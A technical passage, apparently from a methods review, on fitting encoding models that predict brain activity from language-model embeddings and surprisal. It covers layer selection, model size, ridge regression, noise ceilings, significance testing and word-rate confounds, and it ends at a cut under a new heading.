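Intermediate layers often fit brain activity best (Caucheteux and King, 2022, cited in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, 2026), but the position of the peak varies. Antonello and colleagues found it about three quarters of the way up in the OPT models. In the LLaMA models, it came earlier and accuracy then declined slowly. Lin, Zhu and Schuler compared four depths in the Pythia models and found that the layer a quarter of the way up generally did best.

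The best layer also depends on the brain area. Binhuraib and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the very first vectors best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, while layer 6 best predicted those in the language network. The middle layers may usually predict best because they contain the richest and most abstract features. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) tests this explanation against next-word prediction.

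Researchers rarely know the best layer in advance, so many fit an encoding model to each layer and report the highest score. If they pick the layer using the test data, that score is too high on average. Each score includes some error from the limited test data, and the layer with the highest score tends to be one whose error happened to be positive.

Suppose all 48 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 0.20, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 48 scores will then be about 0.222 on average. For a model with 12 equally good layers it will be about 0.216. The deeper model seems better only because its best score is chosen from more layers. In real data neighbouring layers have similar vectors and therefore similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows if researchers choose a layer separately for each voxel, because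 measurements of single voxels are noisier.

The remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data, or to settle on one before looking at the scores. Pasquiou and colleagues avoided the choice by joining the vectors from all layers into one. Their models had at most four layers, but with 48 layers of 1,600 numbers each, the regression would have 76,800 features per word.

### Larger models

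Antonello and colleagues tested models far larger than GPT2-XL, until then usually the largest used in brain research. Their data came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. Across OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, average accuracy over the cortex rose by about 4.4% with each tenfold increase in size, then levelled off beyond about 30 billion.

The researchers suspect that the plateau comes from the regression and not from the language models. The regression was fitted to about 33,000 time points and used four delayed copies of each feature to allow for the slow blood response. The 30-billion-parameter model has vectors of 7,168 numbers, which makes 28,672 features. The 66-billion-parameter model has vectors of 9,216, which makes 36,864 features, more than there were time points. More recordings would help with this, and the amount of recording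 affected accuracy much more than model size did. Fitting on ten times as many stories raised the accuracy of predictions from the smallest model's vectors by 122%.

Electrode recordings, which avoid the blurring of the blood response, show a similar trend. Ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a half-hour podcast of about 5,000 words, and the analysis used 160 electrodes that responded to language. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size across four families of models, from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, and flattened at around 7 billion. It also rose within the GPT-Neo family, whose models were all trained on the same text, so the trend did not depend on differences in training text. The best layer came earlier, relative to the model's depth, in larger models.

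The score for each electrode was the highest correlation across all layers and 161 time offsets from the start of the word. The models had between 6 and 80 layers, so part of the rise could come from deeper models having more chances at a high correlation. However, neighbouring layers and offsets give similar results, so there are far fewer independent chances than combinations of layer and offset.

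Oota and colleagues looked for the smallest model that would do as well as the large ones. They compared three more recent families, LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, at sizes from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using fMRI recordings of nine people listening to *Moth* stories. Models with 3 billion parameters matched those with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion were clearly worse. In the Qwen family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, on a scale where 1 is the estimated noise ceiling. The 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower.

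Two features of the design make it hard to generalize from the early plateau. The models had only 20 words of context, so large models could not show any advantage in using longer passages. The data for fitting had just 3,737 time points, and with four delayed copies even the smallest models supplied more features than that. Oota and colleagues also took each model's highest score across layers, which may have slightly favored the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 36 layers, over the 7-billion-parameter one, with 28.

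Oota and colleagues then compressed the models, either by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) or by setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning). The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.924 before compression and 0.907 after half its weights were pruned. Two quantization methods gave scores of 0.930 or more, while a third, GPTQ, lowered the score to 0.910. They treat GPTQ as an exception and the models as otherwise robust to compression, but 10% pruning also gave 0.910, which they count as preserved. The loss from GPTQ was consistent across listeners in some comparisons, but it was small.

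Compression often worsened the models' performance on tests of grammar and discourse but had little effect on how well they predicted brain activity. Models of about 1 billion parameters, however, kept their test performance but predicted brain activity less well. An encoding model apparently doesn't need everything that makes a language model good at language tests.

### How the fit develops during training

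AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tracked how well language models fit the brain's language network as the models were trained. They used eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they tested 34 copies saved by the developers, from the untrained network to the finished model, which had processed about 300 billion tokens.

To keep vector length from affecting the comparison, they used the neuroscientists' localizer to select the same number of units (individual vector entries) from every model. In five brain datasets, the fit stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and levelled off after peaking at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. In another model, SmolLM2-360M, the average score was 0.50 after 250 billion tokens and 0.54 after 4 trillion.

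The fit rose at the same time as scores on tests of grammar, an ability AlKhamissi and colleagues call formal competence. Scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the fit levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly represents the formal structure of language. The timing is consistent with that, but many properties of a model change together early in training, and Oota and colleagues found that compressing a model can remove some of its grammatical ability with little change in fit.

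The evidence is also weaker for listening than for reading. The first saved checkpoint of SmolLM2-360M reached 1.00 of the estimated noise ceiling on Pereira2018, where people read short passages, but only 0.19 on Blank2014 and 0.04 on the Narratives dataset, where they listened to stories. An average over the five datasets therefore mostly reflects the reading results.

With the number of units held constant, larger models had no advantage. Among the fully trained Pythia models, the average fit declined from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

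### Better vectors or just longer ones

A larger model usually has longer vectors, which give the regression more features. Lin, Zhu and Schuler argue that this explains most of the apparent benefit of size. They first tested 25 trained models of up to 66 billion parameters and found that larger models fitted three of their five datasets better, including Pereira2018. The Natural Stories fMRI recordings, their only data from listeners, showed no significant trend.

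They then compared trained Pythia models with untrained copies of the same size. The untrained vectors also fitted most of the datasets better as they got longer. An untrained network mixes the current word with earlier ones at random, and a regression given thousands of these mixtures can often find a useful combination. Reservoir computing uses the same effect by training only a simple readout on top of a large random network.

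Lin, Zhu and Schuler subtracted each untrained model's score from its trained counterpart's to measure what training added. The difference shrank significantly with model size in 14 of 20 comparisons. In both fMRI datasets and one of the reading datasets, it fell to about zero for models with more than a few billion parameters.

Equal scores for long random vectors and trained embeddings seriously challenge the idea that larger models represent language more as the brain does. But the scores can have different sources. The random vectors might predict the slow drift of a recording while the trained ones predict responses to meaning, and subtracting one correlation from the other would not reveal this. A stronger test would put both sets of vectors into one regression and measure how much the trained ones improve its predictions.

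Different controls for vector length also give different results. With a fixed number of localized units, AlKhamissi and colleagues found no benefit of model size. In the electrode recordings, the benefit remained when every model's vectors were reduced to the 50 combinations that varied most across the story, although accuracy was much lower overall. Those combinations can draw on the whole vector, while localized units are a small selection from it, so both results could be correct for different parts of what a large model computes. The brain data also differed. For now, the benefit of size depends on the control and the dataset, and it is best established for models below a few billion parameters.

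### Why surprisal and embeddings can diverge

Larger models could have embeddings that predict brain activity better even though their surprisal fits worse. A language model converts its final vector into probabilities in one fixed way, which training has tuned to predict text. An encoding model does not use that conversion and instead learns its own weights from brain data.

A simplified example shows what difference this makes. Suppose a voxel's response to a word depends only on how unexpected the word is to a person, $a$. A large model has read far more than any person, so its surprisal also contains a component $b$ that reflects its extra knowledge, and

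$$s = a + b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, surprisal correlates with the voxel's response at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If $b$ has three times the variance of $a$, the correlation drops to 0.5. But if $a$ and $b$ are separate entries in the model's vector, a regression can predict the response perfectly by assigning weights of 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, however much $b$ varies. The vector may also have gained other useful entries, such as one for the person a pronoun refers to, and these can improve its predictions too.

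AlKhamissi and colleagues observed such a divergence within single models. They measured how well the embeddings fit the brain and how well surprisal correlated with people's reading times. The two measures rose together until about 2 billion tokens of training, then diverged. In the larger models they were negatively related late in training, when the embeddings kept their fit to the brain but surprisal became less correlated with reading times.

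Surprisal also normally comes from the last layer, while the embeddings in brain studies often come from the middle. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin, Zhu and Schuler, used the model's final conversion step to get probabilities from earlier layers, and found that surprisal from intermediate layers fitted human data better than surprisal from the last layer. Large models may therefore still compute fairly human-like expectations in their intermediate layers, then revise them in the last layers to predict text better.

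## Aligning words with scans, fitting the regression and scoring it

Researchers resample the word features to one value per scan volume and allow for the slow blood response. They then fit the regression weights on some stories and use them to predict brain activity during another. In the LeBel dataset, the test story is usually "Where There's Smoke", a ten-minute *Moth* story by Jennifer Hixson, so many published scores measure how well a model predicts activity during those ten minutes.

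### From word times to scan volumes

To find when each word was spoken, LeBel and colleagues first transcribed each story, matched the transcript to the recording with speech-alignment software and corrected the result by hand. They then represented each feature, such as surprisal, as a series of spikes, with one spike at the midpoint of each word and a height equal to the feature's value for that word. An embedding of 1,024 numbers gives 1,024 such series.

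With mean pooling, a timing shift of a few milliseconds can move a word near the boundary between two scan volumes from one to the other. Sampling can also make fast changes look slow. A feature that rises and falls every 2.1 seconds, sampled every 2 seconds, looks like a slow wave that repeats every 42 seconds, and a regression could wrongly match it to a slow change in the brain.

LeBel and colleagues avoid both problems with a Lanczos filter. It suppresses changes faster than one cycle in four seconds, the fastest that scans two seconds apart can represent. A common version weights each word by its distance $u$ from the scan volume, measured in TRs:

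$$L(u) = \frac{\sin(\pi u)}{\pi u}\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi u/3)}{\pi u/3} \quad \text{for } |u|<3, \text{ and } 0 \text{ beyond.}$$

A word spoken exactly at the time of a volume has a weight of 1. A word halfway between two volumes has a weight of 0.61 in both, and a word between one and two TRs away has a small negative weight, which sharpens the filter. The resampled value is the weighted sum of the values for nearby words, so resampled surprisal still rises with word rate. Summing assumes that the brain's total response is the sum of its responses to individual words.

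LeBel and colleagues also prepare the recordings by subtracting slow drift, estimated over a two-minute window, and scaling each voxel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They discard ten volumes at each end of a scan, which leaves about 290 of the 310 volumes for "Where There's Smoke". Subtracting the drift removes scanner artifacts, but it can also remove a real response to something that changes over many minutes, such as the mood of a story.

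### Allowing for the delayed response

Because the blood response lags by several seconds, each scan mostly reflects earlier words. One solution is to assume a fixed response curve. The default in SPM, a widely used analysis package, is

$$h(t) = \frac{t^{5}e^{-t}}{5!} - \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{t^{15}e^{-t}}{15!},$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds since the word. The first term peaks at five seconds, and the second produces a shallow dip below baseline later on. Each word adds a copy of this curve, multiplied by the word's feature value, and the sum of the overlapping copies is the regressor. This operation is called convolution. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* applies it to every dimension of the embeddings and then samples the smooth result at the scan times.

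A fixed curve needs only one weight per feature, but the results depend on the curve being right. The formula Lin and Schuler print for their surprisal analysis gives a curve that peaks less than one second after the word. The formula's constants match the peak times and widths, in seconds, of a commonly used curve, but it uses them as different parameters. If the analysis used the formula as printed, it compared surprisal with brain activity from several seconds too early. Lin and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models fits worse, and they found the same trend when they analysed the Natural Stories recordings without this curve, pairing each volume with the word spoken about four seconds earlier.

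The alternative is to estimate the curve from the data. Researchers include several copies of each feature, each shifted by a different delay, and let the regression give every copy its own weight:

$$\hat{y}(t) = \sum_j \sum_d w_{jd}\, x_j(t-d).$$

In an example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a finite impulse response model predicts the volume at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each feature has five weights, one for each time, which together describe the voxel's response to that feature, whether the voxel responds early or late.

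The number of delays varies between studies. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses only three, at 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 seconds, around the expected peak. When Binhuraib and colleagues added delays one by one, accuracy levelled off at 9 to 12 seconds in two datasets and somewhat earlier in a third. Longer windows barely improved predictions or made them worse.

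Delayed copies multiply the number of weights. They also let each of 1,024 embedding dimensions have its own response curve in the same voxel, even though the same blood vessels produce all of them. A fixed curve may therefore be better for a short recording, while hours of data from one person can support the more flexible method.

### More weights than the data can support

Hari and colleagues fitted their models to 22 stories, about 260 minutes of speech, which gives about 7,800 volumes at one every two seconds. They used 1,024-number embeddings from Pythia-410m. Each number enters the regression at five delays, so the regression has 5,120 weights for every voxel or other brain signal it predicts. That leaves only about 1.5 volumes per weight, and because neighbouring volumes are similar, they contain less information than the same number of independent volumes would.

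Ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error, overfits with so little data. If a voxel contains only random noise, least squares with $p$ unrelated features and $n$ independent volumes will still explain about $p/n$ of the variance in the data used for fitting. That is 5,120/7,800, or 66%, for the embeddings and 5/7,800, or 0.06%, for surprisal with five delays. The embeddings would therefore have a much better in-sample fit even though the voxel responds to neither.

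The 66% disappears on new data because the fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the training noise. In this idealised example, the squared error on a new story is almost three times as large as the error from predicting the average every time. When there are more features than volumes, as in the largest models that Antonello and colleagues tested, least squares can usually fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways.

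Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and the solution is

$$w = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y.$$

$y$ is the list of 7,800 measurements from one voxel. $X$ is a table with 7,800 rows, one for each volume, and 5,120 columns, one for each delayed feature. $X^{\mathsf T}$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The product $X^{\mathsf T}y$ measures how strongly each column varies with the voxel's activity, while $X^{\mathsf T}X$ measures how the columns vary with one another. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for this overlap. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives ordinary least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows all the weights shrink towards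 zero.

The shrinkage is uneven. If a combination of features has a total squared variation of $d^2$ over the story, ridge regression multiplies its least-squares weight by

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 100$, a combination with $d^2 = 1{,}000$ keeps 91% of its weight, but one with $d^2 = 10$ keeps 9%. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the weights only slightly for combinations that vary a lot in the training stories, and much more for those about which the data provide little evidence. This helps when two delayed copies of a feature are nearly identical, because least squares might give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

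Some researchers also reduce the number of features before fitting. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, keep the combinations of embedding dimensions that together contain 90% of the variance, then make eight delayed copies of each. Reducing the features makes the regression easier but discards low-variance combinations without checking whether they predict brain activity.

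Scoring on held-out data removes the embeddings' automatic advantage over surprisal but still leaves them at a disadvantage when data are limited. Four hours of speech are enough to estimate five surprisal weights well, but not 5,120 embedding weights. The embeddings' score would probably rise with more data, so even if surprisal matches them on a small dataset, they could still contain more information about the brain's response.

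### Choosing the penalty

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the features, the amount of data and the noise in the voxel, so researchers choose it by trial. LeBel and colleagues cut the training stories into chunks of 40 volumes, or 80 seconds, and set aside about a fifth of the chunks at random. They fitted weights to the rest using many values of $\lambda$ and measured how well each set of weights predicted the chunks they had set aside. They repeated this with different chunks, took the value that did best on average and refitted the model on all the training stories. The chunks need to be several times longer than the blood response, or too much of each one would overlap with responses to words in the training data.

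Researchers don't use the test story to choose $\lambda$. If they picked $\lambda$ by its score on "Where There's Smoke", that score would be too high, for the same reason as when they pick a layer on the test data. When no separate test story exists, they use nested cross-validation. The annotation study of movies, for example, divides its recordings into five parts and holds out each in turn for scoring. It then splits the remaining four parts five ways to choose $\lambda$.

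Each voxel can have its own $\lambda$, or the whole brain can share one. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) choose $\lambda$ separately for every voxel and cite earlier work in which different kinds of penalty gave similar results as long as $\lambda$ was chosen this way. Separate values usually improve accuracy, but they shrink the weights by different amounts in different voxels. LeBel and colleagues therefore recommend a shared value for studies that compare weights across the brain, as Huth and colleagues did for their atlas. A model can also have a separate penalty for each group of features, such as surprisal and embeddings.

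### Correlation and explained variance

Once the weights are fixed, the model predicts a time course for the test story. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted values $\hat{y}_t$ and the measured values $y_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_t-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2 \sum_t(\hat{y}_t-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}},$$

where a bar marks the average over time. The main alternative is $R^2$, the proportion of variance explained:

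$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}.$$

Correlation measures whether the predicted and measured time courses rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If the measured signal goes 2, −2, 4, −4 and the prediction goes 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4, the correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is only 0.19. Hari and colleagues saw this in real data, where some of the best-predicted signals had high correlations even though the predicted changes were clearly the wrong size. Ridge regression makes such errors more likely because it shrinks the predictions.

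Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, give the exact relation between the two scores. If both time courses have a mean of zero and the prediction's standard deviation is $\gamma$ times that of the measured signal, then

$$R^2 = 2r\gamma - \gamma^2.$$

When predicted and measured changes have a correlation of 0.30, $R^2$ depends on how large the predicted changes are. It is highest, at 0.09, when they are 0.30 times as large as the measured ones. It falls to zero at 0.60 times and to −0.40 when the two are equally large. The squared correlation is therefore the proportion of variance the model would explain if its predictions had the ideal size.

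The choice of score also affects the fit, because the value of $\lambda$ that gives the best correlation may not give the best $R^2$. LeBel and colleagues warn that a very strong penalty can produce predictions that explain almost no variance but still correlate well with the signal. Correlation is a reasonable score for testing whether a feature tracks a voxel's activity, but it can't show whether the model predicts the right size of increase in activity for a surprising word.

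### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person's scans differ each time they hear the same story. Researchers estimate the highest possible score, the noise ceiling, by playing the story more than once. Suppose each recording is the sum of a response to the story, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and independent noise, with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The correlation between two recordings is then

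$$v = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

A perfect model predicts the noise-free response, so its correlation with one recording is $\sqrt{v}$. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that the square root appears because only one of the two time courses contains noise.

If two recordings of a voxel correlate at 0.25, the ceiling on a model's correlation is 0.50. A model that scores 0.30 in this voxel reaches 60% of the ceiling, but it explains 0.09 of a possible 0.25 of the variance, or 36%. Both percentages are correct, but papers sometimes confuse them. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts responses to films, reports a correlation of 0.54 after division by the ceiling and describes this as 54% of the explainable variance. The share of explainable variance is the square of that correlation, about 29%. The 37% that Shain and colleagues reported for their surprisal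 model is already a share of variance, and would be about 61% on the correlation scale.

Averaging repeated recordings reduces the noise and raises the ceiling. With $N$ recordings it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/N}}.$$

In the same voxel, averaging ten recordings raises the ceiling from 0.50 to 0.88 and the same model's score from 0.30 to about 0.53. LeBel and colleagues played their test story five times, and Antonello and colleagues used a test story with ten repeats. Raw scores from such averages are not comparable with scores from stories that people heard once.

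By the fifth hearing of "Where There's Smoke", the listener knows how the story ends and may remember many of its phrases, but the language model still assigns every word the same surprisal. If the brain's response to unexpected words fades with repetition, averaging the recordings across hearings will understate the effect of surprisal on someone hearing a story for the first time.

When nobody hears a story twice, researchers estimate the ceiling from other people's responses. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes three methods:

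- Leave-one-out correlation compares each person with the average of everyone else.
- Trial-to-mean correlation compares each person with an average that includes that person.
- Leave-one-out prediction fits a regression from a group of people to the remaining person, repeats this with groups of different sizes and extrapolates to an infinitely large group.

Including a person's own recording in the group average inflates the ceiling estimate. With five people whose recordings are pure noise, each person's recording still correlates with the group average at 0.45, because it makes up a fifth of that average. All three methods also miss reliable responses that only one person has. A model fitted to that person can predict these responses, so its score could legitimately exceed a ceiling estimated from other people.

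Low ceilings make normalised scores unreliable. Suppose a voxel has a true ceiling of 0.15 and a model scores 0.10, or 67% of it. If sampling error lowers the estimated ceiling to 0.08, the model appears to reach 125%. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found in simulations that ceiling estimates vary more when the ceiling is low, so a map of the best normalised scores can highlight the noisiest voxels. Antonello and colleagues replace any ceiling below 0.25 with 0.25, and LeBel and colleagues use a minimum of 0.3. With a minimum of 0.25, the model in this example would score 40%. Setting a minimum prevents absurd values, but the score then depends partly on the minimum chosen.

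The usual ceiling also accounts only for noise in the test data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues define it as the score the true model would get with unlimited training data. A model with exactly the right features but trained on only four hours of recordings would fall short of it, so a score below the ceiling does not prove that the features lack something. Raw correlations, normalised correlations and the ceilings are most informative together.

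### Testing against chance

A small correlation can arise by chance, especially between signals that change slowly. With 290 independent measurements, correlations between unrelated series have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a correlation of 0.15 would be unusual. But successive volumes are not independent. If each value in both series correlates at 0.8 with the one before it, the 290 volumes contain about as much information as 64 independent ones. The standard deviation then rises to about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.15 would not be unusual.

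A permutation test estimates this chance distribution from the data. LeBel and colleagues cut the measured response into blocks of ten volumes (20 seconds), shuffle the blocks and correlate the shuffled response with the model's prediction. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a correlation as high as the real one. Shuffling blocks destroys the match between story and response but preserves the smoothness within each block. Shuffling single volumes would destroy the smoothness too, which would make high correlations seem less likely to occur by chance than they are. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) uses the same block length and 5,000 permutations.

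Another method, the circular shift, moves the whole response forward by a random number of volumes and puts those that run off the end at the beginning. It preserves the order of the volumes except at one join. However, 290 volumes allow only 289 shifts, and neighbouring shifts give similar results. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) argues that no method is best in every case, because the properties a method preserves define the null hypothesis it tests.

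The way features are shuffled can change how many results count as significant. Hari and colleagues divided each listener's brain activity into 100 components and shuffled the stimulus features in time 1,000 times. Between 82 and 93 components were significant in every listener, including those whose average correlation was only about 0.1. If they shuffled individual volumes rather than blocks, the test was too lenient, and some of the weaker components may be unrelated to the story.

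Researchers also need to correct for the number of tests. Among 80,000 voxels that don't respond to the story, about 4,000 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The usual correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the voxels declared significant.

### New stretches, new stories and new people

A score on held-out data supports claims only about similar material. The easiest fair test is a new stretch of the same story. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) divides a story into five continuous segments and predicts each from the other four, so the held-out segment has the same narrator, characters and topic as the training data. Holding out single volumes at random is not a fair test, because nearly identical neighbours in the training data inflate the score.

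Responses to a new story are harder to predict, because the model cannot rely on what was specific to the training stories. But one story covers few topics. If "Where There's Smoke" barely mentions numbers, a voxel that responds to numbers will seem unpredictable even if its weights are right. LeBel and colleagues suggest leaving out each training story in turn, which tests the model on much more varied material. Their *Moth* stories are all autobiographical monologues, though, so success on them does not show that the weights would predict responses to conversation or a news broadcast.

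Most encoding studies fit new weights for every participant. This tests whether the same features generalise to new people, but not whether one person's weights predict another person's activity. The second test also requires a way to match areas across brains. Hari and colleagues found that their best-predicted components had similar time courses in different listeners, but the components' locations matched less closely. This suggests that some of what the models learn is shared, although the researchers still fitted the weights separately for each listener.

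The number of participants also limits the statistics. Block permutation can show that a model predicts one person's activity better than chance, but to draw conclusions about people in general, researchers have to test whether the effect is consistent across participants. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each participant's effect to see how often chance would produce an average as large. With three participants there are only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.125, even if the effect is strong in all three.

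## Separating linguistic prediction from word rate and acoustics

Surprisal can predict activity in a new story, and in new listeners, even if the brain isn't responding to how unexpected the words are. When a storyteller speeds up, each scan volume covers more words, more syllables and more sound, so its total surprisal also rises. A brain area that responds to the number of words or syllables, or to the sound, will seem to respond to surprisal unless the analysis accounts for them.

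### Why total surprisal follows word rate

Adding up surprisal creates an overlap with word rate even when fast speech is no less predictable than slow speech. Suppose a scan volume contains $n$ words with surprisals $s_1, \dots, s_n$, so that its total surprisal is

$$S = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n.$$

The number of words per volume, $n$, has mean $E[n]$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n$. Each word's surprisal has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and does not depend on $n$ or on the other words.

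A volume with $n$ words has an average total of $\mu n$ bits, so the covariance between $S$ and $n$ is $\mu\sigma_n^2$. The total varies partly because words differ in surprisal, which contributes $E[n]\sigma_s^2$ to its variance, and partly because volumes differ in the number of words, which contributes $\mu^2\sigma_n^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(S, n) = \frac{\mu\,\sigma_n}{\sqrt{E[n]\,\sigma_s^2 + \mu^2\sigma_n^2}}.$$

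If words average 5 bits of surprisal with a standard deviation of 4, and volumes average six words with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between word count and total surprisal per volume is $10/\sqrt{96+100} = 10/14$, or about 0.71. Word rate then accounts for about half the variance in total surprisal (0.71² = 0.51), even though the speaker's pace is unrelated to how predictable the words are.

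The slow blood response can strengthen the overlap. Suppose it adds up the words from three volumes. If the speaker keeps the same pace through all three, both $E[n]$ and $\sigma_n$ triple, and the correlation rises to 0.87 because the differences between individual words partly cancel out while the difference in pace accumulates. If the pace changes independently from one volume to the next, the correlation stays at 0.71.

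Faster recordings have the same problem. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) relates surprisal to electrical activity measured at the scalp, sampled 25 times per second. It represents surprisal as a spike at the start of each word, with zeros in between. At three words per second, a sample contains 0.12 words on average. With the same $\mu$ and $\sigma_s$, the formula then gives a correlation of 0.76 between these spikes and a series that only marks word onsets. The study therefore includes word onsets in its regression, along with the changing loudness of the speech and the background noise.

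### Whether fast speech is less predictable

Hari and colleagues, whose brain data came from *Moth* stories, also found that word rate and surprisal rise together. They attribute this to faster speech containing more unpredictable words. But summing surprisal across words produces a positive correlation even without this tendency, and research on speech timing mostly suggests that faster speech contains more predictable words.

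Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to calculate the surprisal of words in a large collection of English conversations. The average was about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. A word that lasted 100 milliseconds longer than average had 0.55 bits more surprisal. This is partly because unusual words tend to be longer, but speakers also took longer over the same word when the context made it less expected, and they paused more before surprising words.

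*A surprisal-duration trade-off across and within the world's languages* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for individual speech sounds in recorded Bible readings. Sounds that were more surprising lasted longer in 319 of 600 languages, and no language showed the reverse. Uriel Cohen Priva found that people who talk fast tend to use more common words and simpler grammar (Brown University, 2017).

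If fast speech is more predictable, the overlap should be weaker than the formula suggests, but it probably won't disappear. Going from six to seven words in two seconds shortens the average time per word, including pauses, from 333 to 286 milliseconds. If Bergey and DeDeo's result for single words carried over to whole volumes, average surprisal would fall by about 0.26 bits with each extra word, and the correlation in the example would drop from 0.71 to about 0.57. The correlation would disappear only if average surprisal fell by about 0.83 bits per extra word, so that fast and slow volumes contained roughly the same total surprisal.

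Rehearsed stories may differ from conversations and Bible readings, so Hari and colleagues could still be right about *The Moth*. A better test would correlate word rate with the average surprisal per word instead of the total.

### Averaging and residualising

Averaging removes the overlap that comes from summation. The average surprisal of a volume, $S/n$, has expected value $\mu$ for any $n$, so in the simplified case it is uncorrelated with word rate.

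However, the average may be a poor description of the brain's response. If a region responds to every surprising word, six equally surprising words in two seconds should produce more activity than one such word followed by silence, but the average is the same in both cases. The average is also noisier when there are few words, and undefined when there are none.

Hari and colleagues instead residualised surprisal. They predicted the surprisal time series from word rate with a linear regression and kept what was left:

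$$\tilde{S} = S - (a + b\,n).$$

In the simplified case, $a$ is zero and $b$ equals $\mu$, so residualising subtracts 5 bits for each word. A volume with eight words and 46 bits has a residual of 6 bits, and so does one with three words and 21 bits. Subtracting the average from each word's surprisal before summing would give the same result.

Residualised surprisal still reflects the number of surprising words but has no linear correlation with word rate in the same volume. However, it may correlate with word rate in neighbouring volumes, which matters because the brain response is spread over several seconds. To prevent this, researchers can predict surprisal from several delayed copies of word rate and use the residuals.

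### Joint regression and separate penalties

Researchers can also leave surprisal as it is and add word rate to the same regression as a nuisance regressor. In ordinary least squares, this gives surprisal the same weight as residualising it on all the nuisance regressors. The choice affects only the weights of the nuisance regressors.

Joint models of this kind are common. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, notes that many fMRI studies have included word rate and similar features since the 2016 atlas. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* scores embeddings by how much they improve on a baseline of acoustic energy, word onsets and word frequency.

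With ridge regression, joint fitting and residualising are no longer equivalent. Suppose a voxel's noiseless response depends only on word rate, with a true weight of 1. Word rate and surprisal each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.71. If the penalty is half of each feature's sum of squared deviations, ridge regression gives word rate a weight of 0.57 and surprisal a weight of 0.20. Surprisal gets a positive weight because dividing the response between two correlated features reduces the penalty. Residualising surprisal against word rate first would bring its weight to zero.

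The problem can be worse with embeddings, because many of their entries may contain a trace of word rate. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.001 for a thousand weights of 0.001. It can therefore attribute the brain's response to word rate to the embeddings, even when word rate is also in the model.

Banded ridge regression addresses this by giving each group of features its own penalty. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, choose the weights that minimise

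$$\Big\lVert y - \sum_{i=1}^{m} X_i w_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2,$$

where $X_i$ contains the features in group $i$, $w_i$ their weights and $\alpha_i$ the penalty for that group. In the example, removing the penalty on word rate while keeping the one on surprisal gives the correct weights of 1 and 0.

Researchers choose the penalties by testing values on validation data, as in ordinary ridge regression. A large group of uninformative features can get a heavy penalty while a single useful nuisance regressor gets almost none. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty possible values for each of six groups make 64 million combinations.

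### Variance that two features share

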